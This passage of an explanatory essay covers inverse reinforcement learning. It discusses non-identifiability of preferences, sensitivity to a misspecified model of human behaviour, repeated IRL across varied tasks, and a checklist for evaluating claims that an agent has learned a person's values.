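More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her entire policy. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about their paper, compares the situation with two scientific theories that make exactly the same predictions. Their relative probability never changes, and the choice between them doesn't matter for prediction. But it matters a great deal for an assistant, which should please the old clients under one explanation and drive them away under another.

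Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably rule out the explanations based on habit and on wanting whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Adding one short step turns any such program into a description of the policy, so the program can't be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. These two explanations need only a few lines more than that description, so they are among the simplest available.

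A sensible explanation probably needs much more, because it has to include how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference. They offer the claim that a sensible explanation needs more as a conjecture, with informal arguments, and acknowledge that simplicity depends on the programming language. But the argument about opposite goals doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't tell from simplicity whether she wants to keep her clients or lose them.

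A fixed model of the advisor avoids the problem by assuming part of the answer. β-rationality rules out an owner who is perfectly wrong, because her most likely action would be a mistake. It still allows an owner who wants nothing, because when every action has the same value, none is a mistake and any behaviour is β-rational. It also allows a sufficiently small reward for doing whatever she does most often. Neither explanation is a problem for the theorem, because paying refunds is optimal under both. A softmax model with a known β excludes more, since an owner who wanted nothing would refund only half the time.

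The designer can't test such an assumption using the owner's choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, because it defines what counts as a mistake. They consider noisy rationality too strong and simplicity too weak, and hope researchers can find an assumption in between. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests they already share some assumptions of this kind. A designer could use these shared assumptions by asking the owner to mark the replies she regrets. Her answers would be useful evidence, though Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own values can depend on something as trivial as question order.

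### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Nobody has an exact model of how a person makes decisions, so a designer needs to know which errors in the model matter. Some are harmless if the environment stays the same. For example, an observer who assumes twice the owner's true β will still rank all policies correctly, though an agent with the same wrong β may stop delegating too early.

The softmax form can also be wrong without affecting the recommended action. An observer who fits a softmax model always concludes that the owner's most frequent action is the best. If it is, he recommends the right action but may still misjudge how much the choice matters. If the owner misreads one letter in ten whatever the amount, she will refuse a deserved $20 refund as often as a deserved $2,000 refund. The observer would then infer from the model that the two mistakes are equally bad. An assistant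 relying on that inference, with time to check only one of the letters, would have no reason to choose the one about the $2,000 refund.

Other small errors can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the owner decides to refund 505 letters out of 1,000, but a badly designed form turns 10 refunds into refusals. The observer sees 495 refunds and concludes that she prefers to refuse. If β is 100, the values of the two actions differ by only 0.0002, so the mistake hardly matters. But if she is so inattentive that β is 0.1, the same frequencies imply a difference of 0.2.

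*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024, the paper that preceded Skalse's thesis of the same title) proves that none of the three main models of behaviour (optimal choice, softmax choice and a version that rewards randomness) is robust in general to small changes in the observed policy.

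These results show what can happen, and the measure of error makes them seem somewhat worse than they are. That measure ignores the scale of the rewards, so it counts a reversed preference as a large error even when the person is almost indifferent. The results do show that a model can fit behaviour well and still estimate the reward badly. Skalse also cites somewhat encouraging experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong models produced large errors but better models reduced them.

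A wrong discount factor can cause harm even if everything else is right. Suppose the owner is indifferent between $90 now and a favour from a client next month. If she gives next month a weight of 0.9, the favour is worth $100 to her. An observer who assumes a weight of 0.5 will infer that it is worth $180. If someone later offers her a choice between $150 now and the same favour now, an assistant that relies on this estimate will take the favour, although she would prefer the money.

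Omitting information from the record can have a similar effect. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward may reflect beliefs or constraints that the model omits. If the owner refuses refunds at the end of each month because the account is empty, an observer who never sees the balance may conclude that she becomes less generous then.

The algorithm won't necessarily reveal that the assumed model of behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own. More data will make the designer's estimate more precise without correcting for the wrong model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides tools for working out which errors a given model tolerates, so a designer can analyse a new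 model of the advisor before collecting data.

### What varied tasks add

Watching the same person in different situations removes much of the ambiguity about their utility function. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose own reward function, θ, stays the same across a series of tasks. Each task has a known environment and adds a known reward, R, and the person acts optimally for θ + R. For a self-driving car, θ might include courtesy to pedestrians, while R rewards the car for parking.

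Two versions of θ produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Changing the environment reveals differences due to reward shaping, as the complaints desk did, and the known rewards fix the scale.

If the agent can design the tasks, it can find θ quickly. It lets the person either stay in a state or move to a neutral one worth zero, and adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If she leaves, θ plus that amount is at most zero. The agent adjusts the amount so that each task halves the range of possible values for θ. If θ starts out somewhere between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find it to within 0.01. One task can test every state at once, so the number of tasks needed doesn't grow with the number of states.

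Usually the agent can't choose its tasks. In the other version of the problem, tasks arrive in any order, even one designed to cause trouble:

1. The agent sees the task and proposes a policy.
2. The person checks it. If it loses no more than ε compared with her best policy, she does nothing.
3. Otherwise the agent has surprised her, and she demonstrates the best policy.
4. The agent discards the values of θ that the demonstration contradicts.

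The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a kind of stretched ball, around the values of θ that remain possible, and acts as if the centre were correct. When it surprises her, the demonstration shows that the true θ lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. This always reduces the volume by at least a fixed percentage, and the true θ stays inside, so the number of surprises can't exceed

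2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of separate quantities in θ. With ε at 0.1, the limit is 101 surprises for three quantities, 1,064 for ten and about 121,000 for a hundred. It doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so an assistant that handles a million letters has the same limit as one that handles ten thousand. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of surprises must grow at least in proportion to d.

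An agent can stop surprising the person without having identified θ. If the same task arrives every day, the agent can copy her first demonstration and never surprise her again, while learning nothing more about her. Amin and colleagues show that the agent has identified θ, to within ε, once no possible task could surprise her. But an agent that can't choose its tasks can't bring this about. Even an agent that can choose the known rewards needs an environment with enough variety. If every reply the owner could send would take equally long, her choices would never show how much she dislikes delay.

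The guarantee also depends on the person acting optimally, since a single bad demonstration may permanently eliminate the true θ. The known rewards provide some protection against the argument about goals and errors, because an owner who accepts a bonus when it is worth having is evidently not acting to minimize her bonuses. But she might respond sensibly to bonuses and still act against her deeper values, like the diner who gives in to doughnuts. Amin and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. They also assume that she can judge every proposal. Their limit on surprises counts a fatal mistake the same as any other surprise.

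For a designer who uses delegation, this creates a conflict between getting the agent to act well and identifying the reward function. An agent whose only goal is to act well should stop delegating once it can do so without the advisor, which may leave it with a record of her choices in only a narrow range of situations. To identify the reward function, the designer has to arrange extra delegations in unusual situations. Where a real test would be dangerous, the advisor can make the choice in a simulation, though she may be less careful when nothing is at stake.

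### A checklist for claims that an agent has learned someone's values

1. Find out which reward functions remain possible. If the method returns only one, ask what made it choose that one. It may have been a convention, like setting the reward for refusing to zero. Check at least a constant reward and a few shaped versions of the answer.
2. Compare the agent with a plain imitator. Train a system to copy the advisor's most frequent action without any reward function, and test both on the same new cases. If they do equally well, the results don't support a claim about values.
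3. Check how much the tasks varied. List what the person might care about, and look for choices in which those things conflicted. If safety and speed always favoured the same specialist, the record can't show which matters more to her.
4. Work out what each remaining reward function recommends in the situations where the agent will operate. If they all agree, it doesn't matter which is correct. If they disagree, the agent should delegate there. When the person's beliefs are also unknown, include several versions of those too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach to AI systems, asking which actions a system might take in a changed environment when the observer doesn't know its model of the world.
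5. Change the model of the advisor and repeat the analysis. Halve and double β, let it differ between kinds of decision, try another discount, and add a bias that she plausibly has. Keep only the conclusions that survive, or state which assumption they need.
6. Look for evidence about mistakes that doesn't come from the choices themselves. For example, ask the person which decisions she regrets, and ask again a month later with the questions in a different order.
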